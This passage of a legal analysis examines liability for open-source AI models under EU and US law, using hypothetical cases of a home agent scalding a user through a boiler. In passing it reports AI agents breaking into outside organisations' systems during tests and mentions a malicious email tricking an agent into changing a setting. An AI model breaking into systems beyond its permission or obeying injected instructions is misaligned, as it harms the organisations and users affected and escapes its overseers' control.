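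Many custom licences do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or impose extra terms once a product passes a certain number of users. Liquid AI's licence therefore does not qualify, because it limits commercial use. Meta's Llama 3 licence does not qualify either, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, even though this term affects very few companies.

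Licence terms that ban dangerous uses are harder to classify. The guidelines first state that a licence should not restrict use except to ensure attribution and sharing on the same terms. They later allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A ban on using a model to attack power stations should therefore be acceptable, but a long list that also prohibits spam and embarrassing content probably goes too far.

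The guidelines containing this concession expressly do not apply to liability law, so a licence with a narrow safety clause could satisfy the Commission and still be too restrictive for the open-source exclusion in the product liability directive. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice either, although the Commission will follow them when it decides whom to fine.

Some publishers prefer to keep their models out of the EU. If a publisher clearly and unequivocally excludes use and distribution there, but an integrator still sells a system containing the model in the EU, the Commission treats the integrator as the model's provider. The publisher then doesn't need the open-source exemption, and probably couldn't claim it, because its licence bars use in the EU.

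### What counts as making money from a model

A model also loses the exemption if its publisher makes money from access to it. Besides charging a price, the European Commission counts dual licensing, where academics use the model for free and businesses pay, and paid support that people must buy before they can use the model. It also counts hosting a model only on the publisher's own site if visitors must pay or see advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data has the same effect, with a narrow exception for security.

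The company in variant C probably keeps the exemption, because its paid site is not the only way to get the model, but it should still expect strict liability for the same weights. The AI Act's test is more generous because it depends mainly on whether people must pay for the model, in money or otherwise, while the directive's test depends on whether the supply is commercial.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

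The Commission does not want each of the thousands of people who retrain open models to take on a provider's duties. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

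Suppose the volunteers in variant D trained their model with 6 × 10^23 operations. The small firm becomes the provider of a new model if its retraining used more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^23 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate how many operations the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

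The small firm therefore probably owes none of the model duties, although the product liability directive treats it as the manufacturer of the whole model. It may still have duties as the provider of the agent it sells, for example under Article 50.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the new model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must meet all the duties for such models.

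Computation is a convenient test because modifiers can estimate it. But it is a poor measure of danger, since fine-tuning that uses little computation can weaken a model's safety training. The Commission could still treat a modifier who does this as a provider, even below the threshold, because the threshold is only an indication and a significant change in systemic risk is enough in principle.

### Research and the publication of code

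Researchers have two further exclusions, neither of which depends on a licence. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *Position*, argue that these exclusions fit badly with the way AI researchers work. Major conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models with their papers. Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service for research but does not mention placing one on the market, and an upload that anyone can download may count as placing it on the market even if it is free. Article 2(8) covers only what happens before the system is placed on the market. Publishing the results could thus end the protection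 the project had while it was private.

The requirement that research be the "sole purpose" adds to the uncertainty, especially when a university works with a company. The open-source exemption for systems does not cover high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. A research team that published one could be responsible for risk management, data governance and documentation throughout the system's life, and might have no budget for this work.

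The argument depends heavily on what counts as commercial activity. A university that publishes a model with a paper and earns nothing from it would ordinarily seem to be outside the market. Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" should include professional activity generally, because the Act also protects fundamental rights and expressly applies to public authorities. They also note that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity for deployers but not for providers.

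This reading goes further than the text requires. The references to public bodies still have a purpose if "commercial" keeps its usual meaning, because a public authority can supply a system commercially or put one into service without any commercial activity. The Commission also seems to take a narrower view. In a footnote to its guidelines, it says it disregarded several small models when setting the 10^23 threshold because non-commercial groups had trained them only for research, making them unrepresentative of models that should be in scope.

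The problem is more serious for research units inside companies such as Google or Meta, whose publications are easier to connect with a business. But if they publish a general-purpose model without systemic risk under an open licence, their main remaining duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that publishes a working high-risk system would bear the heaviest burden.

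Wernick and Meding suggest publishing weights without an interface, since the high-risk rules apply to systems. They also suggest stating that a release is for research only, but if that restriction is in the licence of a general-purpose model, the model loses its open-source exemption. Wernick and Meding accept that regulators are unlikely to prioritise research organisations, but expect cautious university lawyers to discourage publication anyway. The omnibus left both research exclusions unchanged.

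### How the exemptions entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no exemption for open-source software and no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Parliament proposed to exempt open-source AI components, except in prohibited systems, high-risk systems and systems subject to transparency duties. These exceptions resemble those in today's Article 2(12). Parliament expressly refused to extend the exemption to foundation models, roughly the models that the Act now calls general-purpose.

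In December 2023, negotiators reached a compromise that gave open general-purpose models their current partial exemption. The exemptions for systems and models have such different conditions partly because the first came from a debate about software components and the second from a later bargain about documentation.

### Dates and fines

The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

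| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of older generative systems |
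| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products such as gas boilers |

Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025).

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can still fine an exempt publisher that has no copyright policy or training-data summary. For systems, the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of turnover for breaking a ban, and 15 million euros or 3% for most other breaches. Small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two amounts for these breaches.

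### How publishers on Hugging Face have responded

Few publishers mentioned the Act one month after the new fines became possible. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the public models, datasets and demo apps created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026. They searched some 4.2 million repository cards, where publishers describe their work, along with about a million discussions and more than 70 million descriptions of file changes.

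The researchers searched for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA". Two of them independently read every match and sorted it into categories, agreeing in 96% of cases and settling the rest by discussion. They discarded most matches for "AIA", many of which referred to Arosi, a language with that language code.

Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 described models, 211 datasets and 171 apps. The researchers also found 41 relevant discussions and 132 relevant changes.

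About four in five of the cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some publishers declared that their model complied, while others told users in the EU that they were responsible for compliance themselves. The statements rarely explained how anyone had complied. In 137 cases the repository used the Act as material, for example to train a model that answers legal questions. Other repositories offered tools for checking compliance.

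In nine model cards, publishers claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply. One argued that its model was not general-purpose because it was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. It presented that figure as a threshold in the Act, but the figure is an indicative one from the Commission, and a model below it can still be general-purpose if it is unusually capable.

Fifteen of the discussions alleged a breach of the Act, but one user had started ten of them, and others reported that user as a spammer in three cases. In another discussion, a publisher said it had withdrawn two older image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements.

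Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many publishers stay silent because they rely on the open-source exemption. They warn that uploading a model to Hugging Face is not enough to qualify. They cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models there declared a licence in machine-readable form. A model with no licence at all cannot meet the Act's conditions.

The figures do not measure compliance. A publisher can post a training-data summary without naming the Act, and a card that names it may be wrong. The researchers considered only English text on one platform at one point in time, and left out private and access-restricted repositories. They did not systematically check whether a few owners had copied the same statement across many repositories.

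The comparison with 4.2 million cards also exaggerates the silence. More than half of those cards belong to datasets and apps, to which Article 53 does not apply, and many of the models are small or lightly retrained versions whose publishers are not providers under the Commission's guidelines. A better test would check only general-purpose models whose publishers count as providers for the two documents that even exempt publishers must produce.

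### What an exemption changes in a claim for damages

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but it can affect a product liability case, because a court presumes that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

An exempt publisher has no duty to produce these documents, so a claimant cannot use their absence to trigger this presumption. The advantage is small, because the duty to provide documentation for the authorities would rarely count as a rule meant to prevent burns. The duty to inform integrators is a closer case, since that information covers the model's limitations. A claimant could argue against a non-exempt publisher that a warning about temperature settings would have prevented the accident.

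The rules most likely to trigger the presumption are those on risk management, logging, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems, and on risk assessment for models with systemic risk. The open-source exemptions do not remove any of these rules, and the claimant can still rely on the directive's other presumptions.

The exemption does not help the volunteers in variant A in this respect, because they are outside strict liability anyway. The company in variant C may benefit slightly, because its free weights can expose it to strict liability and still be exempt from the documentation duties. If its model has systemic risk, the company owes the full set of duties, and failing to assess a relevant danger could count against it in court.

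For the integrator in variant B, the date of sale could matter more than any exemption. Suppose it supplies a boiler manufacturer with an agent that serves as a built-in safety component and keeps no logs. If the boiler first reaches the market in 2029, the missing logs break a rule for high-risk systems, and the injured user can ask the court to presume a defect. If the same design was already on the market in 2027 and has not changed significantly since, the logging rule does not apply, and the user has to establish the defect another way.

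## Suing an exempt publisher for fault in Europe

The user in variant A recovers nothing under strict liability, because the European Union's product liability directive does not cover the volunteers who published the model. The volunteers may still owe damages for carelessness. Article 2(4)(b) of the directive preserves an injured person's claims under national law on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. Recital 9, in the Council of the EU's text, gives fault as an example.

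Each member state has its own law on fault. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, according to the European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), since withdrawn. Volunteers in Brazil could therefore be sued under German law for a scalding in Munich.

### What a claimant must prove in Germany and France

Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a comparable right must pay for the damage if they acted intentionally or negligently. The claimant has to prove the injury, the careless act or omission, and the causal link between them.

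Section 823(1) covers the user's physical injuries. It probably also covers the loss of the files if the user kept them on a private disk, because some German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk. It does not cover the stray payment, which is a purely financial loss. The user could claim that loss under section 826, but only by proving that the volunteers caused it intentionally and in a way that offends good morals.

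French law has no such list of protected interests. Under article 1240 of the Civil Code, a person whose fault causes damage to someone else must repair it, and article 1241 extends this to negligence. The user can in principle claim all 51,000 euros, but must prove fault, damage and causation. In 2023, in cases about the drug Mediator, France's Cour de cassation gave two examples of fault by a producer: keeping a product in circulation despite knowing it is defective, and failing to watch for its risks.

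In both countries, a user who has a contract with the volunteers may be worse off than one who doesn't. In the potato-pulp case, the German court applied the lenient standard for gifts to the farmer's tort claim as well as the contract claim. So if a court regards the licence as a gift contract, the user probably has to prove gross negligence or intent even under section 823. French courts generally do not let one party to a contract sue the other in tort over its performance, so a French user who had accepted the licence would have to sue in contract and overcome the "as is" clause.

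The table assumes that the user has proved ordinary carelessness and causation.

| Situation in variant A | Injuries: 40,000 euros | Files: 3,000 euros | Stray payment: 8,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, no contract | Yes | Probably | No |
| Germany, licence treated as a gift | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| France, no contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A German user who wants compensation should therefore argue that downloading the model did not create a contract. The volunteers would benefit from arguing that it did, even though their clause suggests they never wanted to be bound.

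### How much care an unpaid publisher owes

Under German law, a defendant is negligent if they fail to take the care the situation requires, and inexperience is no excuse. French judges similarly compare the defendant with a reasonable person. Working for free does not in itself lower either standard, but it can affect which precautions a court considers reasonable. A court is likely to consider how serious the danger was, how much a precaution would have cost and what the people downloading the software could be expected to check for themselves.

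Volunteers who publish a general language model can hardly test it with every appliance someone might connect to it. But if they publish a home agent with ready-made boiler controls, a court could expect them to test it on a real or simulated boiler and to include a fixed temperature limit, which takes a few lines of code.

A publisher's duties may continue after the release. German courts require manufacturers to monitor their products in use, though it is uncertain how far this applies to hobbyists. Still, volunteers would find it hard to defend leaving the download page unchanged after reading several reports of overheating. The Prototype Fund advises open-source authors to disclose known faults and, as far as possible, to list the software components they used. Such a list takes little effort and helps recipients find out whether a fault discovered elsewhere affects them.

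German law sometimes makes the defendant prove it was not careless. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a farmer whose chickens had died after receiving a contaminated vaccine. It held that the manufacturer had to show it was not at fault, because the farmer could not know what had happened in the factory. In 1991 it applied the same rule to a small restaurant that had given wedding guests salmonella.

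It is unclear whether the rule extends to unpaid volunteers. The court's reasoning applies less well to volunteers who work in a public repository, where anyone can read the history of each change, but it still has some force if they kept the training records private. Even if the rule applies, it only concerns fault, so the user would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the accident.

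### Why the clause does not stop an injured guest

A guest scalded in the user's house has no contract with the volunteers, so the "as is" clause does not bind them in either country. French law also treats liability under articles 1240 and 1241 as a matter of public policy, so no agreement can exclude it in advance.

A French guest would do better to base the claim on the general duty of care than on a breach of the licence. French courts let an outsider rely on a breach of somebody else's contract as a fault, but in 2024 the commercial chamber of the Cour de cassation held that an outsider who does this is subject to the limits on liability in that contract. An "as is" licence also contains no promises, so the volunteers would have little to breach.

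In Germany, a guest may be in a stronger position than the user. The gift standard protects the volunteers against claims by the user, who received the gift, but a casual guest can sue them for ordinary negligence. Oddly, the volunteers might owe 40,000 euros if their carelessness injures a guest, but nothing if the same carelessness injures the user who installed the agent.

The clause may still reduce the damages if it warned somebody. A user who read a specific warning about boilers and ignored it shares the blame. A general "as is" statement does not mention any danger, and the guest probably never saw it.

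The guest can often sue the user more easily than the publisher. Under article 1242 of the French Civil Code, a person who controls a thing is liable for harm it causes, without proof of fault, and a court would probably find that the user controlled the boiler. French home insurance usually covers this kind of liability. In Germany the guest would have to show that the user was careless, for example by letting an untested agent control the hot water.

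### Why variant A is hard to win

The user can rerun the same weights, but also needs evidence of what the volunteers did and knew. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions do not apply, because the volunteers are outside its scope. German civil procedure gives claimants no general right to search the other side's files, although a court can order a party to produce particular documents. A French court can order measures to secure evidence before a trial if the claimant has a legitimate reason.

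Open development sometimes makes up for this, because volunteers tend to discuss faults in public. A volunteer's message complaining that the agent had overheated the water again would be strong evidence of knowledge. It could even show gross negligence, which would let the user succeed under the gift standard.

Causation is harder to prove than in a strict liability case, where the claimant only has to connect a defect to the damage. Suppose the user complains that the volunteers never tested the agent on a boiler. The user has to show that a careful group would have run that test, that it would have revealed the fault and led to a correction, and that the corrected agent would not have caused the scalding. If each step is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole chain is about 51% likely, and German judges normally require much more certainty than that.

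The cost of suing may deter the user. The loser in a German civil case generally pays the court's fees and both sides' legal costs at statutory rates, and a technical expert can be expensive. If the user has a 30% chance of winning 43,000 euros and would have to pay 20,000 euros after losing, the expected gain is 12,900 euros and the expected loss is 14,000 euros. The claim is then not worth bringing, even if the volunteers could pay.

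An exempt publisher may not be able to pay damages. A loose group of volunteers often has no money of its own, and the user has to find out which member was careless, even if that member is known only by a pseudonym. A volunteer's private liability insurance might pay, depending on its exclusions. If it does not, a user who wins a judgment may be unable to collect it, for example because the volunteer is a student with no savings.

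### What the Cyber Resilience Act could add to the standard of care

Judges deciding what a careful software publisher does may look to legislation on software security. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products "with digital elements", mainly hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Some of its provisions have applied since September 2026 and the rest will apply from December 2027, according to *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, a guide by the law firm BCLP.

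The duty to report is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

BCLP notes that the Act defines software as computer code. A home agent clearly meets that definition, but a file of weights published on its own may not.

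The Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Under recital 18, regular releases alone do not make a project commercial. An open-source component that other manufacturers build into their products is commercial only if its original manufacturer makes money from it. Development by a non-profit organisation is not commercial if all earnings after costs go to non-profit objectives. The Act therefore does not cover the volunteers in variant A.

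A foundation that supports open-source software can have lighter duties as an "open-source software steward". A steward is a legal person that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. Companies can also be stewards, but individual volunteers cannot, because they are natural persons.

The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. Stewards must also cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but the European Commission notes that they do not face administrative fines. On a literal reading, Article 24 takes effect only in December 2027, so the reporting duty that began in September 2026 binds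 manufacturers but not yet stewards.

A steward that is exempt from fines can still be sued for damages. If a foundation had no way of receiving security reports and an attacker used a known flaw to overheat a boiler and injure a user, the user could cite Article 24 as evidence of what a careful foundation does. The argument is weaker against individual volunteers, because the legislature chose not to impose these duties on them. A court might still expect them to take the simplest steps, such as giving an address for security reports.

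The Act is also about security rather than safety in general. If the agent misjudged the temperature with no attacker involved, a vulnerability policy would have made no difference. The Act matters more if a malicious email tricked the agent into changing the setting.

### How open-source groups changed the Act

The Commission's September 2022 proposal excluded non-commercial open-source software, but it treated charging for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity, even if the charge only covered costs. The encyclopaedia article *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that several open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect on open source software development". In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which runs the main repository of Python packages, objected that it could become liable for products containing code it had never earned anything from.

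In response to these objections, the final text no longer treats support charges that only cover costs as commercial activity. It also places no duties on developers who contribute code to a project that is not their responsibility. Under recital 20, merely hosting software in an open repository is not commercial supply. The European Parliament and Council also added the category of steward so that foundations would not have to meet a manufacturer's full duties.

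The Act also provides for voluntary security attestations, which developers, integrators or users can finance. An attestation could help a publisher show that it had been careful, but the lack of one should be only weak evidence of carelessness, since nobody has to obtain one.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have eased fault claims

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as the new product liability directive. The AI Liability Directive would have left the definition of fault to national law but made some facts easier to prove. Unlike the product liability directive, it would have covered any victim, including companies, and any loss that national law compensates.

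Under Article 3, a person considering a lawsuit over a high-risk AI system could ask its provider or professional user for relevant evidence. If the provider or user refused, a court could order them to disclose it, provided that the claim was plausible and the order was necessary and proportionate. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

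Article 4 dealt with the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. A court would presume this link if three conditions were met:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

If the system was not high-risk, the court also had to find that proving the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant. The defendant could rebut the presumption in every case.

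If the volunteers had seen the agent overheat water in a test and published it without a temperature limit, the user would have had to prove this carelessness and show that the agent's command caused the scalding. The court could then have presumed that the missing limit led to the dangerous command, without the user having to explain how the model produced it. But if the agent had only recommended a setting and the user had turned the dial, the proposal would not have applied, because a human decision would have come between the output and the damage.

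The proposal never mentioned open-source software, so its effect on open releases depended mainly on whether the publisher had duties under the AI Act. The explanatory memorandum ruled out requests for evidence to anyone without such duties. The agent in variant A is probably not a high-risk system, so the volunteers would not have had to disclose anything.

The volunteers could still have faced the presumption of causation. A special rule restricted that presumption for people who used an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, but it was meant for people like the homeowner who installs an agent and did not clearly protect hobbyists who publish one. The presumption would have been of limited use to the injured user, who would still have had to prove that the volunteers were careless and then find a way to collect damages.

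### Why the Commission withdrew it

Work on the proposal stopped until the AI Act was adopted, and the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. That September, a study for the European Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and eventually turning it into a regulation on liability for all software, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's page tracking the file.

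Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) disagreed about whether the directive was needed. According to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, a liberal MEP had heard from stakeholders that existing law covered every known case. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for Parliament's work on the directive, replied that companies already faced 27 national liability laws and that a common text would make things easier for them.

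The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In May, Parliament's internal market committee rejected the text as premature by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The withdrawal became official in October 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

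### The October 2026 debate on bringing it back

The subject came up again after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes a growing dispute over who is responsible for harm that occurs before a product is released. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

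Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council" and said no agreement had been in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already covered some aspects of liability.

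Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should answer for harm just as the maker of an exploding phone charger does. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, according to Stanciuc. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. She accused the Greens and socialists of living on "a completely different planet" while European developers fall behind.

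Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had pointed out in an interview shortly before the debate that fines punish a company without paying its victims. According to Soares, Benifei also argued that the withdrawal left people struggling to prove fault and causation when an AI system makes its own decisions.

Síkela's reference to the product liability directive is a better answer, at least for consumers injured by commercial products. But a company whose servers an agent has damaged cannot use that directive. An agent that is still being tested may not be on the market, so the directive may not apply to it either. Victims in these cases have to prove fault under national law, as the user in variant A does, although they would be suing companies that can afford to pay.

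Reviving the 2022 text would help those victims more than it would help the user in variant A. A new act that covered development, as van Sparrentak proposes, could affect open releases much more. Without an exemption, it could make volunteers liable for a model they developed but never sold.

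## Suing the publisher of an open model in the United States today

If the boiler accident happened in the United States, state law would determine who pays, because Congress has passed no general product liability statute. Many state courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), though some, including Florida's, still start from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*. A user can claim strict liability and negligence in the same suit.

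The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant. Volunteers in another country who posted a file for anyone to download may have too little connection with the user's state. The user would then have to sue them where they live.

### Whether a model is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A downloaded model is not tangible, so the user has to argue that it is similar enough.

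The main obstacle is a line of cases on whether information is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product.

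The best-known ruling on an AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so the court had to assume that her allegations were true. It held that the app was a product for her claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The court cited a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit somebody.

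In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending design-based claims from social media to AI, whereas an Arnold & Porter article on Mondaq describes the product question as still open. Chambers' reading is closer to the wording of the order, but the order does not bind other courts.

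AI companies still dispute that chatbots are products. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A California court has grouped similar suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product.

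The boiler claim fits into product liability more easily than a claim about a conversation. The agent sent a command and a machine carried it out, so the harm did not depend on anyone believing an idea. If the agent had only recommended 80 degrees and the user had turned the dial, the case would be more like the mushroom book case. A file of weights released without any working software is harder to classify, and American courts have no statute that expressly includes software, as the EU directive does.

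The user must also prove a defect. For design defects, the Restatement's test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The National Law Review notes AI developers' objection that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. That objection is weaker here because the user can propose a fixed temperature limit outside the model, and an expert can test that limit without explaining the model's reasoning. The proposal is more persuasive against whoever wrote the boiler controls than against a publisher that released only weights.

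### Whether a free release is commercial

Section 1 of the Restatement applies strict liability to those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". A person who sells an old lawnmower to a neighbour is not in that business. The volunteers in variant A are probably not either, even if they publish new versions often, because they charge nothing and have no related trade.

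Charging nothing does not protect a company in the same way. Section 20 covers commercial distribution without a sale, including by businesses that provide products to promote "some other commercial activity", typically as free samples of goods such as shampoo. The company in variant C fits this description well because its free weights attract developers to its paid hosting service. The argument that the free copies compete with the hosting is weak, because a free sample can also replace a purchase.

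Section 20 is clearer on this point than the EU directive, whose recital on open-source software mentions only a price or personal data. But Section 20 is not a statute, and a court that follows the older Restatement would have to extend a rule written for sellers to cover publishers of open models. In 1994, Florida's Supreme Court similarly extended strict liability to businesses that lease products.

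### What the clause can exclude

Even a user who clicked to accept the licence can usually bring a product liability claim for an injury. Under section 18, disclaimers and waivers do not bar otherwise valid claims for harm to people against commercial sellers or distributors of new products. The company in variant C cannot use its "as is" clause to defeat the claim for 40,000 euros. Section 18 does not cover property damage, so the clause might still exclude the 3,000 euros for the files if it is part of a valid contract.

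Section 18 does not help a user who sues unpaid volunteers, because they are not commercial distributors. Contract rules on assent and waiver determine whether the volunteers' "as is" clause blocks a negligence claim. The clause may therefore block an injury claim against volunteers that it would not block against a company.

### When an integrator designs the product

An integrator may combine a sound model with badly designed boiler controls. Section 5 of the Restatement makes the commercial supplier of a component liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective.

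Courts have used this rule to protect suppliers of general-purpose materials. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that made jaw implants from it, and the implants broke down inside patients. In 1996 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that DuPont was not responsible for the implants' design. It reasoned that Teflon had many safe uses and that a supplier could not reasonably be expected to study every product its customers might make.

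A publisher of a general language model can make much the same argument about a boiler app. The argument is weaker for a publisher that released a model specifically for home control, because a tendency to choose dangerous temperatures would then be a defect in the component itself.

In *Garcia*, the court applied section 5 to Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked on the language model LaMDA. The court held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But the mother alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and provided computing services without which the app could not exist. The court found these allegations sufficient to let the claim continue.

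Google told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that it "did not create, design, or manage" the Character.AI app or any component of it. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog) that the tragic facts and the novelty of the technology confused the judge.

The passage about public technology gives more protection to a laboratory that publishes a paper describing a training method than to one that publishes weights. An integrator still has to turn the method into a model, whereas the weights are a file that ends up in the integrator's app, so they resemble a component much more than the method does.

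The second part of section 5 should rarely affect a publisher that has no contact with the integrator, because posting weights and general instructions is not substantial participation in the design of the integrator's product. A company that sends engineers to adapt its model to the integrator's boiler controls faces a greater risk of liability.

The same distinction matters for aiding-and-abetting claims, which require actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. The court in *Garcia* contrasted the services Google had tailored to Character.AI with services open to the general public. An open release is available to everyone on the same terms, so a publisher that gives no further help has a good defence.

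### Whether unpaid volunteers owe a duty of care

A negligence claim does not require a product or a commercial distributor. Besides carelessness and causation, the user has to show that the volunteers owed a duty of care. Under the Florida rule applied in *Garcia*, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others owes a duty if they can control the risk.

Volunteers can argue that they lost control of the model once people downloaded the file. The user can answer that the volunteers had complete control before the release, when they decided what to test and publish. This answer is convincing for a fault that existed at release, but it does not establish a duty to repair copies on strangers' computers.

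Section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* also covers people who give or lend things without charge. Like other suppliers, they must take reasonable care to warn of a danger that they know or have reason to know about and that users are unlikely to notice. The rule concerns physical objects, so a court would have to extend it to a download. If it did, volunteers who had seen the agent overheat water and had not warned users would face a serious risk of liability, as they would under the German rules on gifts.

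The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields individuals who volunteer for a non-profit organisation or public body from liability for ordinary negligence within the scope of their role. It does not shield them from liability for gross negligence or recklessness, nor does it protect the organisation itself. An informal group of friends who share a repository may not qualify as a non-profit organisation under the Act, so volunteers who publish through an educational charity are safer.

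### Modified models and criminal users

New York's highest court has been protective of manufacturers whose customers remove safety features. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it and was injured. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design, even though the manufacturer knew about the change. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, the court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a safety device.

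Other states give more weight to whether the alteration was foreseeable. That test is harder on publishers of open weights, who invite people to modify their models and know that some will remove the safeguards. But foreseeability alone should not decide the case, because nearly any useful tool can be altered dangerously, and a user who sues still has to identify something the publisher should reasonably have done differently.

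A third person's deliberate crime also often breaks the chain of causation, but not if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. OpenAI argues in one of the Florida State cases that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The law professor Jess Miers argues more broadly in Reason that liability is hard to justify when a company has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

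### The suit against Stability AI

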